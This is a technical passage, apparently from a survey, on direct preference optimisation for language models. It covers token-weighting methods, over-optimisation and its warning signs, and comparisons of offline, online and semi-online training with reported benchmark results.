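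Shao and colleagues also tried setting γ above 1, which gives later tokens more weight, and performance dropped below that of ordinary DPO. They conclude that overemphasizing later tokens is harmful. But at γ = 1.01, the token at position 400 counts more than 50 times as much as the first, so this change also greatly increases the influence of length. A hard cut that kept only the first part of each response reached 54.7% on Gemma, barely ahead of DPO with β = 0.1. Like the weaker version in the POET ablation, it cut each response in proportion to its length.

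D²PO did poorly when Xiao and colleagues applied it to Mistral-Base. The length-controlled win rate rose only from 12.9% to 15.1% with DPO and fell from 20.0% to 12.5% with SimPO.

### Selecting tokens by confidence

If early tokens matter because the model's predictions for them are uncertain, a method could select tokens by uncertainty instead of position. ConfPO, from Yoon and colleagues, does this by computing the average token probability in each response and training only on the tokens at or below that average. These were about 40% of all tokens at the start of training and 45–49% by the end. The selection needs no extra computation because training already produces these probabilities.

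ConfPO raised SimPO's length-controlled win rate on all four models tested, though only by 0.3 to 2.1 points. The gains over DPO were larger, from 18.1% to 23.3% on Mistral-Base and from 25.4% to 29.4% on Llama-3-Base. The choice of tokens mattered, since training on the same number of randomly chosen tokens gave 23.3% on Mistral-Base, below both SimPO (27.1%) and ConfPO (28.9%). Training only on high-confidence tokens gave no improvement.

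The tokens that ConfPO selected were spread almost evenly over the responses, which seems to conflict with the idea that the important decisions are concentrated at the start. The two findings can both be true if average uncertainty peaks in the first few tokens while hard choices continue to the end. In that case, the opening is only one of many places where the model can go wrong.

Work from 2026 disagrees even more about which tokens deserve weight. Huang and colleagues criticize D²PO for ignoring the tokens' content. Their method has the model judge which of two responses is better, and weights each token by the attention the model gives it when reaching a verdict. After inspecting their data, they describe opening tokens as usually unimportant starting phrases. Both views could be right, since a phrase can be of little use for judging a finished answer and still steer a model that is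 writing one. However, their method gave some of the highest weights to words such as "Yes", "No" and "True", which often come first.

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, question the focus on uncertain tokens. They found that implicit rewards are noisier where the reference model is uncertain, which would be a reason to trust those positions less. The important tokens also changed during training, and only about a third of those with the highest weights early on were still in the top fifth at the end, so *Se-DPO* keeps recalculating the weights. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 40.8% to 50.6%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 8.2 to 6.9 out of 10. *GAW-PO* (2026) changes only the weights of rejected tokens, and reduces them where lowering a token's probability seems likely to interfere with preferred behaviour.

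### When the end decides

Cutting off the end of a response is risky when the end makes one response better than the other. Suppose two solutions to a mathematics problem have 150 and 200 tokens, and each gives its answer in the last line. POET removes the answer from the longer one. If that solution was correct until a mistake in the last line, the shortened version contains only correct steps, but training still lowers their probability because the solution was rejected. D²PO keeps the answer but gives a token at position 200 less than a fiftieth of the first token's weight.

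ConfPO is better suited to such cases. In one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, the task is to sort five numbers in descending order and name the first. The rejected response ends with the wrong answer, "1", and that token is among the low-confidence ones that ConfPO keeps.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but say that developers rarely use direct alignment algorithms for such tasks. MDPO, the adaptation to mathematical reasoning mentioned in the previous section, is one exception. In a later summary, Xiao and colleagues describe POET as a correction for a specific mismatch, not a rule for every preference dataset.

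POET raised accuracy on school mathematics problems in six of eight comparisons, including from 49.0% to 54.2% for Llama-3-Base with SimPO. With DPO, it lowered the same model's accuracy from 53.6% to 51.1%. All of these models were trained on general chat data, so the scores show that POET usually leaves existing mathematical ability intact. The comparisons didn't test training on pairs of solutions that differ only in the final answer.

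## When the training loss improves and the answers get worse

A DPO run can keep lowering its loss while the model's answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimization, the same term they use when a policy exploits errors in a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit.

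### The rise and fall of the win rate

They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, a loss that becomes zero for a pair once its margin reaches 1. They ran each loss with seven values of β. A smaller β gives the policy a larger KL budget, so it can move further from the reference model. After training each model for one pass through the data, they used GPT-4 Turbo to compare its summaries of 256 held-out posts with human-written ones.

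For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With large KL budgets, most runs had their highest win rate after a quarter of the data, or about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 of those. The exact peak is uncertain because each run was evaluated at only a few points, and a win rate near 50% on 256 prompts has a standard error of three percentage points.

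Larger models over-optimized less. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference than larger models did and began to over-optimize almost immediately. IPO kept the KL divergence lower than the other losses, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimization. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained on HH-RLHF showed the same trends as the Pythia models under DPO and SLiC.

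Within each model size, neither the training loss nor reward accuracy was clearly related to the win rate, much as Chen and colleagues found for ranking accuracy. Some of this is expected because β scales the margin, which makes losses at different values of β hard to compare.

Length doesn't fully explain the decline either. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues added the length penalty from Park and colleagues to the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the model still over-optimized, possibly more than without the penalty. In Park and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the penalized model improved throughout training, so the penalty seems to help only in some settings.

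To describe the hump, they borrowed a formula that Leo Gao and colleagues had fitted to RLHF:

win rate = d · (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The win rate peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). For any a and b, the formula gives 85% of the peak win rate at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence, and 61% at four times that divergence. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The formula also gives a win rate of zero at d = 0, although an untrained policy wins some comparisons. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls, but not this particular formula.

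### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO never scores new text during training, so over-optimization has to arise differently than in RLHF.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trace the problem to the fact, illustrated by the three-response example, that infinitely many policies can reach the same loss, including some that mostly write responses outside the data. Their simplest case has two contradictory labels, one for A over B and one for B over A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the loss is at its minimum whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. The policy might write each of them half the time, or it might almost always write a third response, C. More labels on the same pair wouldn't change this.

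They then tested where the probability goes in practice. A small recurrent network chose among three branches at each step of a tree. They fine-tuned it on three paths, then trained it on a single preference between two of them. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, the paths in the pair tended to lose probability, while a few paths outside the data gained a lot of it. Repeated DPO runs distributed the probability differently, as one would expect if the loss doesn't determine where it goes.

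They also suggest why a small β makes this worse. As in the argument for POET, the value of an opening depends on everything that could follow it, including text that the data never cover. Suppose the reference model gives one continuation a probability of 99% and another 1%. Both are really worth 0, but the trained network overrates the rare one at 1. The value of the opening is then

β log(0.99 + 0.01 · exp(1/β))

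This is 0.02 at β = 1 and 0.54 at β = 0.1. With a small β, one mistake about a rare continuation can make the whole opening more likely.

These arguments show that the loss permits over-optimization, and the tree shows it happening in a very small network. Neither establishes that over-optimization caused the decline in the Reddit summaries, where biased labels or the squeezing effect could also have contributed.

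### Likelihood as a guide

Several of the repairs described earlier try to keep the preferred responses likely. Shi, Land and colleagues tested whether this is a good target in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models on UltraFeedback and a private dataset, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC, with six settings for each. They then used a reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 prompts with answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and other chat models.

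The best models were often in the middle of the range for both the likelihood of preferred responses and the gap between preferred and rejected ones, and they were at the top of neither. In the DPO and IPO runs on UltraFeedback, very wide gaps coincided with worse answers after about 1,000 updates, or half a pass through the data. Adding a supervised term on the preferred responses made little difference unless it changed their likelihood, and a higher likelihood could still mean worse answers. Likelihood had no significant correlation with answer length, so length is unlikely to explain these results.

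Models that gave the preferred responses a slightly lower likelihood wrote more varied text, measured by the number of distinct phrases across their answers. Shi and colleagues think this variety helped the models with new prompts. But models that gave the preferred responses a higher likelihood did better on two tests of factual knowledge, so the best likelihood depends on what the model is for. The link with variety is only a correlation, because changing β or training for longer affects likelihood, variety and quality at once.

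### Two warning signs

If a small drop in likelihood can help and a large one does harm, developers need to know when to stop. Shi and colleagues propose watching the ten most likely tokens at each step of generation. The first warning sign is a fall in their entropy, after an initial rise. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

The table gives an invented example with three tokens instead of ten. Token A is the one in the preferred response.

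| | Start | Middle of training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 80% | 45% | 5% |
| Token B | 15% | 40% | 90% |
| Token C | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Entropy | 0.88 | 1.46 | 0.57 |

At first, A's lead shrinks and the choice becomes less certain, so entropy rises. Later, B becomes dominant and entropy falls. In the DPO and IPO runs, the point where entropy began to fall often coincided with the peak in answer quality.

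The reversal in entropy is more informative than its level. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping training when entropy falls below a threshold, but they don't give a value, and a threshold of 1 would reject the model in the table before training began. The squeezing effect also predicts falling entropy, since it concentrates probability on the most likely token.

The second warning sign is a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. This happened with the hinge loss, where the answers got worse even though entropy kept rising. If the top ten tokens' share falls from 99% to 95%, a 200-token answer sampled at temperature 1 will contain about ten tokens from outside the top ten instead of two. Shi and colleagues warn that such tokens can make a model switch languages mid-answer.

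How much this matters depends on the decoding rule. The paper's evaluation used a temperature of 0.5 and sampled only from the smallest set of top tokens with a combined probability of at least 75%. Under that rule, when the top ten tokens hold more than 75% of the probability, no other token can appear. The flatter distribution within the top ten may therefore have harmed the answers in these tests more than tokens from outside it did.

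Shi and colleagues found both signs in the same experiments they used to support them, but the patterns were similar across datasets and model sizes. In one set of runs, entropy later rose again and the answers improved with it.

### A lower loss with a lower win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) show in *Preference learning made easy* that DPO's loss can mislead even with fresh samples and perfect labels, so fixed data is not the only cause. They argue that an evaluation based on preference data should favour responses that people prefer and weight each response by how often the model writes it. They prove that only the win rate, or a version of it that rescales the preference probabilities, meets both requirements.

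DPO's loss on fixed pairs doesn't meet the second requirement, because it weights responses by how often they appear in the data rather than how often the model generates them. Sampling from the current model fixes that, but the loss still measures how well the implicit rewards predict the labels, not how often the model's answers win.

In one of the paper's examples, people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. The example assumes the Bradley-Terry model holds, so they prefer A to C 93% of the time. With β = 1, each comparison pairs a response from the policy with one from the reference model.

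| | Reference model | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Probability of B | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Probability of C | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Win rate against the reference model | 50% | 69.3% | 70.8% |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The first policy has the lower loss, but it wins less often and has moved further from the reference model. It generates C, the worst response, a third of the time. Its implicit rewards imply that B beats C only 15% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. The second policy's implicit rewards imply 97%, which is too high, and the loss penalizes that overconfidence more. The RLHF objective, computed with the true rewards, is 0.72 for the first policy and 0.77 for the second, which ranks them correctly.

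The win rates differ by only 1.5 points, so the example proves that the two measures can disagree, but not that they often do. The disagreement can be much larger with fixed data.

Zhang and Ranganath favour optimizing a form of win rate directly, as in RLHF and Nash learning from human feedback, where the policy competes against an opponent that is also training. With a KL penalty, any improvement in such an objective means either a better win rate or less drift from the reference model. This guarantee depends on knowing people's true preferences, which a learned reward model only estimates. Supervised training on preferred responses lacks the guarantee and can reach a lower win rate. In the example above, a model trained perfectly this way would win only 53% of comparisons with the reference model.

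The direct objectives were hard to optimize. Zhang and Ranganath used 36 versions of them to train Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF, and the resulting models won between 34% and 70% of comparisons with the starting model. Replacing the learned reward model with the judge used in the evaluation didn't reliably help. Unlike with DPO, a better training loss tended to go with a better win rate. Zhang and Ranganath recommend running such methods with several random seeds, and choosing DPO checkpoints by a measure other than the loss.

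### Later tests and what to monitor

Over-optimization also occurs in larger and newer models. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the 34-billion-parameter Yi on UltraFeedback. With DPO, every model's win rate rose during the first few passes through the data and then fell sharply. The checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss wasn't the best model. Win rates peaked much later than in the Reddit experiments, so developers can't rely on stopping after a fixed share of the data.

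The proposed remedy, PEPO, trains several versions of the model on separate parts of the data. It gives each token the lowest probability that any version assigns to it, then rescales the probabilities. A response stays likely only if every version gives it a high probability. With two or three versions, the win rate levelled off instead of falling. This fits the idea that separate runs drift in different directions where the data don't constrain them, though combining models can also help by averaging out ordinary noise.

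Many other variants can also over-optimize when the KL constraint is weak. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that all but one of the earlier methods it tested did so on a summarization task with β = 0.01. The paper's own method, which reweights the fixed pairs to account for changes in the policy, avoided the decline and kept the KL divergence low.

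Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of the loss as a guide in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with many combinations of learning rate and β. On a scale where 0 is the best combination for chat quality and 1 is the worst, the combination with the lowest validation loss scored 0.62 on average. For the smallest model, it was the worst combination. Differences in β don't explain this, because among runs with the same β, the correlation between a lower loss and better overall results ranged from −0.67 to 0.67. The choice of combination also matters a great deal. The best 4-billion-parameter model would beat the worst about 84% of the time, and the worst combinations left models worse than they were before this training.

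A developer can instead generate answers at regular checkpoints and compare them with the starting model's. Mahadik and colleagues recommend using several chat benchmarks, whose rankings agreed moderately to strongly, and checking separately whether knowledge and reasoning have gotten worse. Two judges ranked the combinations almost identically for models of 1.7 billion parameters or more, but disagreed about the smallest. Judges that agree may still share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, so answer length is worth tracking too. The final score should come from new prompts, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

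Recording entropy, the top tokens' total probability and the KL divergence while generating these answers takes little compute. But the KL divergence rises almost steadily throughout training, so it doesn't by itself indicate when quality has peaked.

The likelihood of the preferred responses is more useful when a task has few correct answers. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations for agents that call software tools. An increase in the preferred response's likelihood over the reference model was a better guide to choosing checkpoints than the margin or accuracy. This differs from what Shi and colleagues found for chat, probably because a tool-calling task, like a mathematics problem, usually has few acceptable answers.

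Generating and judging answers for every setting takes a lot of compute, but short runs can eliminate some settings. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking after about 30% of training had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.90 with the final ranking for the three smallest models, and 0.63 for the largest. A setting that over-optimizes may look better at that point than at the end, in which case the early checkpoint may be the one to keep.

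## The same loss trained on fixed and on fresh samples

DPO and PPO differ in both the loss and the source of the responses. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed only the source in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the same loss to train some models on fixed preference pairs and others on pairs of responses the models had just written. The models trained on fresh pairs wrote better answers but were worse at telling preferred from rejected responses in the fixed dataset.

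### One loss and one set of labels

The loss was IPO, the variant of DPO that trains towards a fixed gap:

gap = log(π(w)/ref(w)) − log(π(l)/ref(l))

loss = (β · gap − ½)²

With β = 0.1, the loss is zero when the gap is 5. The ratio of π(w) to π(l) is then about 148 times its value under the reference model.

A large model stood in for human judgement. Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on human comparisons and used it to relabel every training pair. From then on, its verdicts counted as the truth. The two kinds of training used the new labels differently:

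- **Offline:** the policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs.
- **Online:** a smaller preference model, the proxy, first trained on the same relabelled pairs. The policy then wrote two responses to each prompt, the proxy picked the winner, and the policy trained on the result before writing the next batch.

Each policy and proxy had 770 million parameters. The four datasets covered Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue, and chatbot comparisons from the Chat Arena website. Every policy started from a model fine-tuned on both responses in every pair. For the final test, the golden model compared each policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong fixed policy.

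There is no obvious reason for online training to do better here. In most reinforcement learning, a program that tries something new gets feedback based on how well it actually worked. In this setup, the online policy gets its feedback from a proxy trained only on the offline policy's training pairs, and the proxy may be wrong about new text.

Online training still reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The lead was largest on summaries and helpful dialogue. Both kinds of training over-optimized. Tang and colleagues varied the learning rate, β and training length only for the offline runs, so better tuning doesn't explain the lead. However, they didn't match the amount of computation, and online training needs more.

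### Replaying the online data offline

An online policy's lead might come from training on a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the proxy's labels, and trained a new policy on them offline. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected. They then shuffled the pairs, which changed only when the policy trained on each one.

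On three of the datasets, shuffling removed most of the advantage over the original pairs. A little shuffling did no harm, but beyond some point the results got much worse. So it seems to matter that a policy trains on a pair of responses at roughly the time it would have written them. Chat Arena was a partial exception, since the shuffled data came much closer to online training there.

Offline training might also do worse because its responses are low quality. Tang and colleagues tested this by having the final online policy write both responses in each pair and the golden model label them. Offline training on these strong responses barely improved on the starting model. Two more datasets helped separate quality from other properties of the pairs. The table compares all four datasets, with steps counted from the start of the online run.

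| Source of the two responses | Close to the starting policy | Large contrast between them | Offline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | both | no | among the best |
| Starting policy and step 800 | one | yes | among the best |
| Step 800 and step 4,000 | neither | yes | poor |
| Step 4,000, both | neither | no | poor |

Offline training worked best when at least one response was close to what the starting policy would write. A larger contrast between the responses didn't make up for their being far from that policy. Data close to the starting policy resemble the data from the first stage of online training, and are far easier to obtain than the saved data from a complete online run.

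### Better classifiers that write worse answers

The offline policies' implicit rewards classified 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly. The online policies wrote better answers, even though their classification accuracy stayed just under 50%, which is no better than guessing.

The proxies were better classifiers than either, with training accuracies of about 70% to 90%. Among the offline policies, classification accuracy had little correlation with win rate. Making them better classifiers would therefore probably not have improved their responses much, even though the proxies' higher accuracy made it plausible that offline policies did worse because they classified less accurately.

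Tang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the changing data in online training. An offline policy trains on the same pairs throughout and can gradually learn to tell the preferred response in each pair from the rejected one. An online policy changes a little after each batch, so the next batch comes from a slightly different distribution. It never trains on any fixed set of pairs long enough to classify them well, but each update acts on responses it is currently likely to write.

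The three-response example from the first section shows why fresh samples help. One policy had moved 67% of its probability to C, which appeared in no training pair. Two fresh samples from that policy would include exactly one C 44% of the time. Online training would soon compare C with A or B, and lower C's probability if C was worse.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a similar effect in a system that adjusts sound settings. Offline DPO failed to keep to the required output format when the KL penalty was weak. Online GRPO produced the right format every time, even without a penalty, because each malformed sample immediately earned a negative reward. The two methods use different losses, so the comparison illustrates the effect but is not a controlled test of it.

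The preferred responses in the original dataset lost probability in every setting that Tang and colleagues tested, and the fall was steepest offline. Some fall was likely, because the starting model had already trained on those responses. The policies that wrote the best answers also showed a fall, so it doesn't by itself mean that a model is getting worse.

Even the online policies were far from optimal. If the golden model's preferences follow Bradley-Terry, an optimal policy's implicit rewards would correctly rank any two of its own responses. None of the trained policies ranked their own responses significantly better than chance.

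### The form of the loss and the size of the model

To test whether lowering the probability of rejected responses caused the gap, Tang and colleagues tried Best-of-2, a loss that only trains the policy to imitate the winner of each pair. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets, but on Chat Arena, offline training did about as well or slightly better.

With Best-of-2, however, shuffling the online data did almost no harm. The order of the pairs therefore mattered much more when the loss also pushed rejected responses down. The squeezing effect could explain this, since training on shuffled data often pushes down responses that the policy would hardly ever generate at that stage. Tang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

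Increasing the policy's size to 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between online and ordinary offline training only slowly. On two of three datasets, though, training on the shuffled online data came much closer to online training as the policy grew. This suggests that having a wide range of responses may matter more for larger models, while the order of those responses may matter less.

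It is unclear how far these results generalise, because the models were small and from the older T5 family, and the test prompts came from the training set. The golden model was also a larger model from the same family as the proxy, so its preferences may have been easier for the proxy to learn than people's would be. That would favour online training.

### The reward model as an explanation

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) later found the same gap with DPO as the loss. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, they trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained on that pair. The reward model had learned from the same human preferences as the offline version. GPT-4o preferred the online models' summaries, and their lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points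 when the researchers used less preference data.

Swamy and colleagues nevertheless dispute that fresh samples are valuable in themselves. Neither sampling from a model nor labelling the samples with a reward model trained on old preferences adds information about what people prefer. They also prove that online and offline training should produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and training reaches the optimum.

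Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple function from less data, so a limited number of pairs is enough to train a reward model that judges summaries fairly accurately. Online training then only has to find a policy that scores well under that reward model, while offline DPO has to find a good policy directly, among many more candidates. As evidence that judging is simple, they found that a much smaller reward model was about as good as a large one at picking the best of several summaries.

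This account predicts that the gap will disappear when judging is no easier than writing, and Swamy and colleagues tested it in two ways. In the first test, the model wrote summaries of only two words, and online training added at most about one point to the win rate. In the second, the reward was the word overlap with a human-written summary, and online training gave no improvement. To judge well in this case, a reward model would have to predict the human summary, and it could then write that summary itself.

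Both results fit the theory, but other theories could also explain them. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers more of what the model might write. And if the reward model can't learn word overlap with an unseen summary, its labels will be poor, so online training would be unlikely to help under any theory.

The information argument isn't decisive either. Tang and colleagues' shuffled pairs contained the same information as the ordered ones but produced worse policies when used for training. Another result from Swamy and colleagues suggests that the source of the responses matters. When all the original pairs came from the starting policy, one online round from that policy did about as well as offline DPO. A further online round still improved the DPO-trained model.

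### Judging without being able to write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, agree that a separate reward model usually ranks unseen pairs more accurately than a policy's implicit rewards do. They prove that a policy can rank pairs perfectly without learning to generate correct answers, and so reject the explanation that it ranks them less accurately because it also has to learn to generate.

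This is because implicit rewards measure changes in probability. With β = 0.1, making every correct answer 22,000 times as likely raises its implicit reward by 1. If the model originally had a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a correct answer, this increase brings the chance to only about one in 45 million.

They demonstrated this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect routes, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's implicit rewards were higher for the correct route in 99.3% of unseen pairs, but the model generated no correct routes. This gap is more extreme than the split between classification and writing that Tang and colleagues found.

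Razin, Lin and colleagues suggest that implicit rewards instead depend too heavily on the exact tokens in a response. In one test, they trained models to prefer four phrases expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement. When they reworded the phrases, the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% of the pairs correctly, while separate reward models ranked all of them correctly. The table shows average accuracy for six models trained on UltraFeedback.

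| Test pairs | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Implicit rewards did better on mathematics and code, so they are not always less accurate. These results don't refute Swamy and colleagues' account of why online training leads to better text. Razin, Lin and colleagues accept that a gap between judging and writing may contribute to that difference, and suggest reliance on exact tokens as another possible cause.

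### How one round improves the next

In another theory, online training improves its own data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model of training in which the policy alternates between generating a batch of responses and being trained on it with DPO. Each round moves the policy closer to the ideal one. Its next batch then better covers the responses that matter, so it learns more from the same number of labels.

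They compare the number of labelled pairs needed to get within a distance ε of the ideal policy. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the requirements are

offline: at least C/ε²

online: the larger of R²/ε² and C · ln(R/ε)

Here R limits how far the ideal policy can be from the starting one, and C measures how poorly policies within that distance may cover the ideal policy's responses. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, offline training needs 100,000 pairs and online training about 3,900. Poor coverage increases the number of pairs both methods need, but online training needs fewer additional pairs for each gain in precision.

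The proof assumes that every new pair gets a label that reflects the true preferences, so online training receives new information in each round. In Tang and colleagues' experiment it didn't, because a proxy trained on old labels judged the new samples. The theory explains why fresh labels help, but it doesn't fully explain why fresh samples help when such a proxy judges them.

Kim and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a fixed reward model as the judge. Three offline passes raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 41.3%. Three online rounds raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%, so the online version scored higher only after it had refreshed its data. In a smaller summarization test, offline DPO started to get worse after its first pass, while the online version kept improving over five rounds.

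*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives a case where fresh sampling helps because the policy is too simple to represent the ideal distribution. The policy has one parameter, which can range from −4 to 4. Offline DPO brings it to a value between 0 and 2, while online DPO moves it to 4 and achieves a higher true reward. RLHF does no better than offline DPO in this case, so a separate reward model isn't enough to produce the gain.

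### When fixed responses do better

Zhao and colleagues point out that a model trained on fresh samples can learn only from what it actually writes. This limit matters most for weak models. *InCo-DPO* (2025) trained a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model with DPO on two sets of pairs, one written by the model itself and one by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The stronger model's pairs gave a clearly higher length-controlled win rate. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which were already better at following instructions, the models' own pairs worked better.

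Response quality can therefore matter more than Tang and colleagues' test suggested, at least when the starting model has a lot of room to improve. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) proposes that preference training has two stages, with diverse responses helping more in the first and high-quality ones in the second. Its experiments with five models support the idea that the best source of data changes during training.

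Which source of responses works better also depends on the task. In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did 5.7 and 7.0 percentage points better on mathematics and coding when it trained on its own responses. For creative writing and personal recommendations, responses from other sources did better by about 3 points. A model's own samples may contain the mistakes it needs to correct in mathematics, while writing by people or other models may offer styles it rarely produces.

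Online training can also fail by exploiting errors in the reward model. *CroCo* (2026) compared offline and online DPO on EuroLLM-9B, using the same reward model to choose the pairs in both. On Danish tasks, offline training on the model's own responses gained about 0.6 points, while online training stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. *CroCo* argues that online training kept amplifying the reward model's errors, whereas offline training used the reward model's scores only once, to build the dataset. The difference is small and comes from one model. Because the model also wrote the offline responses, the result is evidence against refreshing the data with that reward model, but not against on-policy data.

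## How often the model must generate its own training data

Developers can also choose a schedule between using a fixed dataset and generating fresh responses at every step. A copy of the model generates the responses, and developers periodically replace it with the newly trained version. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this semi-online DPO and reports that replacing the copy every 5 to 100 training steps usually recovered most of what online training gains over offline training.

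### From no refreshing to refreshing at every step

The refresh interval is the number of training steps before developers replace the copy of the model that generates responses. At an interval of one step, training is fully online. If developers never replace the copy, training is offline, and every response comes from the starting model. All the versions therefore begin with responses from the same source, which makes this a cleaner comparison than one between a model's own responses and a public dataset.

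Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with known answers and on open-ended user requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For the mathematics problems, a program checked each response, and each DPO pair consisted of a random correct response and a random incorrect one. The researchers skipped problems whose responses were all correct or all incorrect. For the open-ended requests, a reward model scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed the pair.

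They also trained models online with GRPO, which learns from a group of responses to each prompt. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests for the models trained on mathematics, and chat results for those trained on WildChat. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates judged by GPT-4, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

| Method | Refresh interval | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
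|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| DPO | never | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| DPO | 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | unstable | unstable |
| DPO | 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 5 steps | not tested | not tested | 78.7% | 49.8% |
| DPO | 1 step | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 1 step | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 54.3% |

On NuminaMath, refreshing every 100 steps closed about nine tenths of the gap between offline and online DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, refreshing every 10 steps closed 95% of it. On Arena-Hard, refreshing every 10 steps closed only 39% of the gap, while refreshing every 5 steps closed 95%. The reported uncertainty on each Arena-Hard score is about two points, which is too small to explain that difference, but it doesn't cover variation between training runs.

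Online DPO and GRPO did about equally well, with DPO slightly ahead on three of the four tests. So the choice between these losses mattered less than whether DPO trained on up-to-date responses.

### Refreshing the reference model too

In the mathematics runs, the semi-online and online versions of DPO also replaced the reference model at each refresh, while the offline version kept the original. This could improve results by itself, because it weakens the KL penalty. Suppose each round of training reaches the optimum from the first section, and the next round uses the result as its reference model. After n rounds, the policy is

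best(y) = ref(y) · exp(n · r(y)/β) / Z

where ref is the original reference model. This is the optimum for a penalty of β/n, so ten rounds loosen the constraint tenfold. At an interval of one step, the reference model is simply the current policy. Every pair then has a margin of zero when the model trains on it, and DPO always gives it the full starting weight of one half.

The chat runs kept the original reference model in every setting, so they are better evidence for the value of fresh responses.

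In mathematics, online DPO was more likely to collapse into very short responses when it kept the original reference model instead of refreshing it, and the validation reward fell. Shorter responses were more often correct at the start of training, which may have pushed the model too far toward making them short.

### What refreshing costs

Semi-online training generates as many responses as online training, but it can generate them in larger batches. With 64 problems per step and 100 steps between updates, the copy of the model that generates responses can answer 6,400 problems in parallel without waiting for the next update. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation in most runs, but they don't report how much time the longer intervals saved.

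Long intervals can also destabilize training. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, so a 100-step interval covered all of them about three times with an outdated copy of the model. The mathematics runs had many more problems, and the same interval worked well there.

In mathematics, the model's predictions also became much less varied (their entropy fell) in every run that refreshed the copy used to generate responses. The offline run showed no fall in entropy, but Lanchantin and colleagues measured entropy on the copy's responses, so they would have missed a fall in the model being trained. Adding a bonus for entropy did not reliably prevent it from falling.

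Adding the supervised term that other groups use against likelihood displacement didn't help in these runs. The preferred responses had not lost much probability, unlike in the refusal experiment, where a model's own responses still caused displacement.

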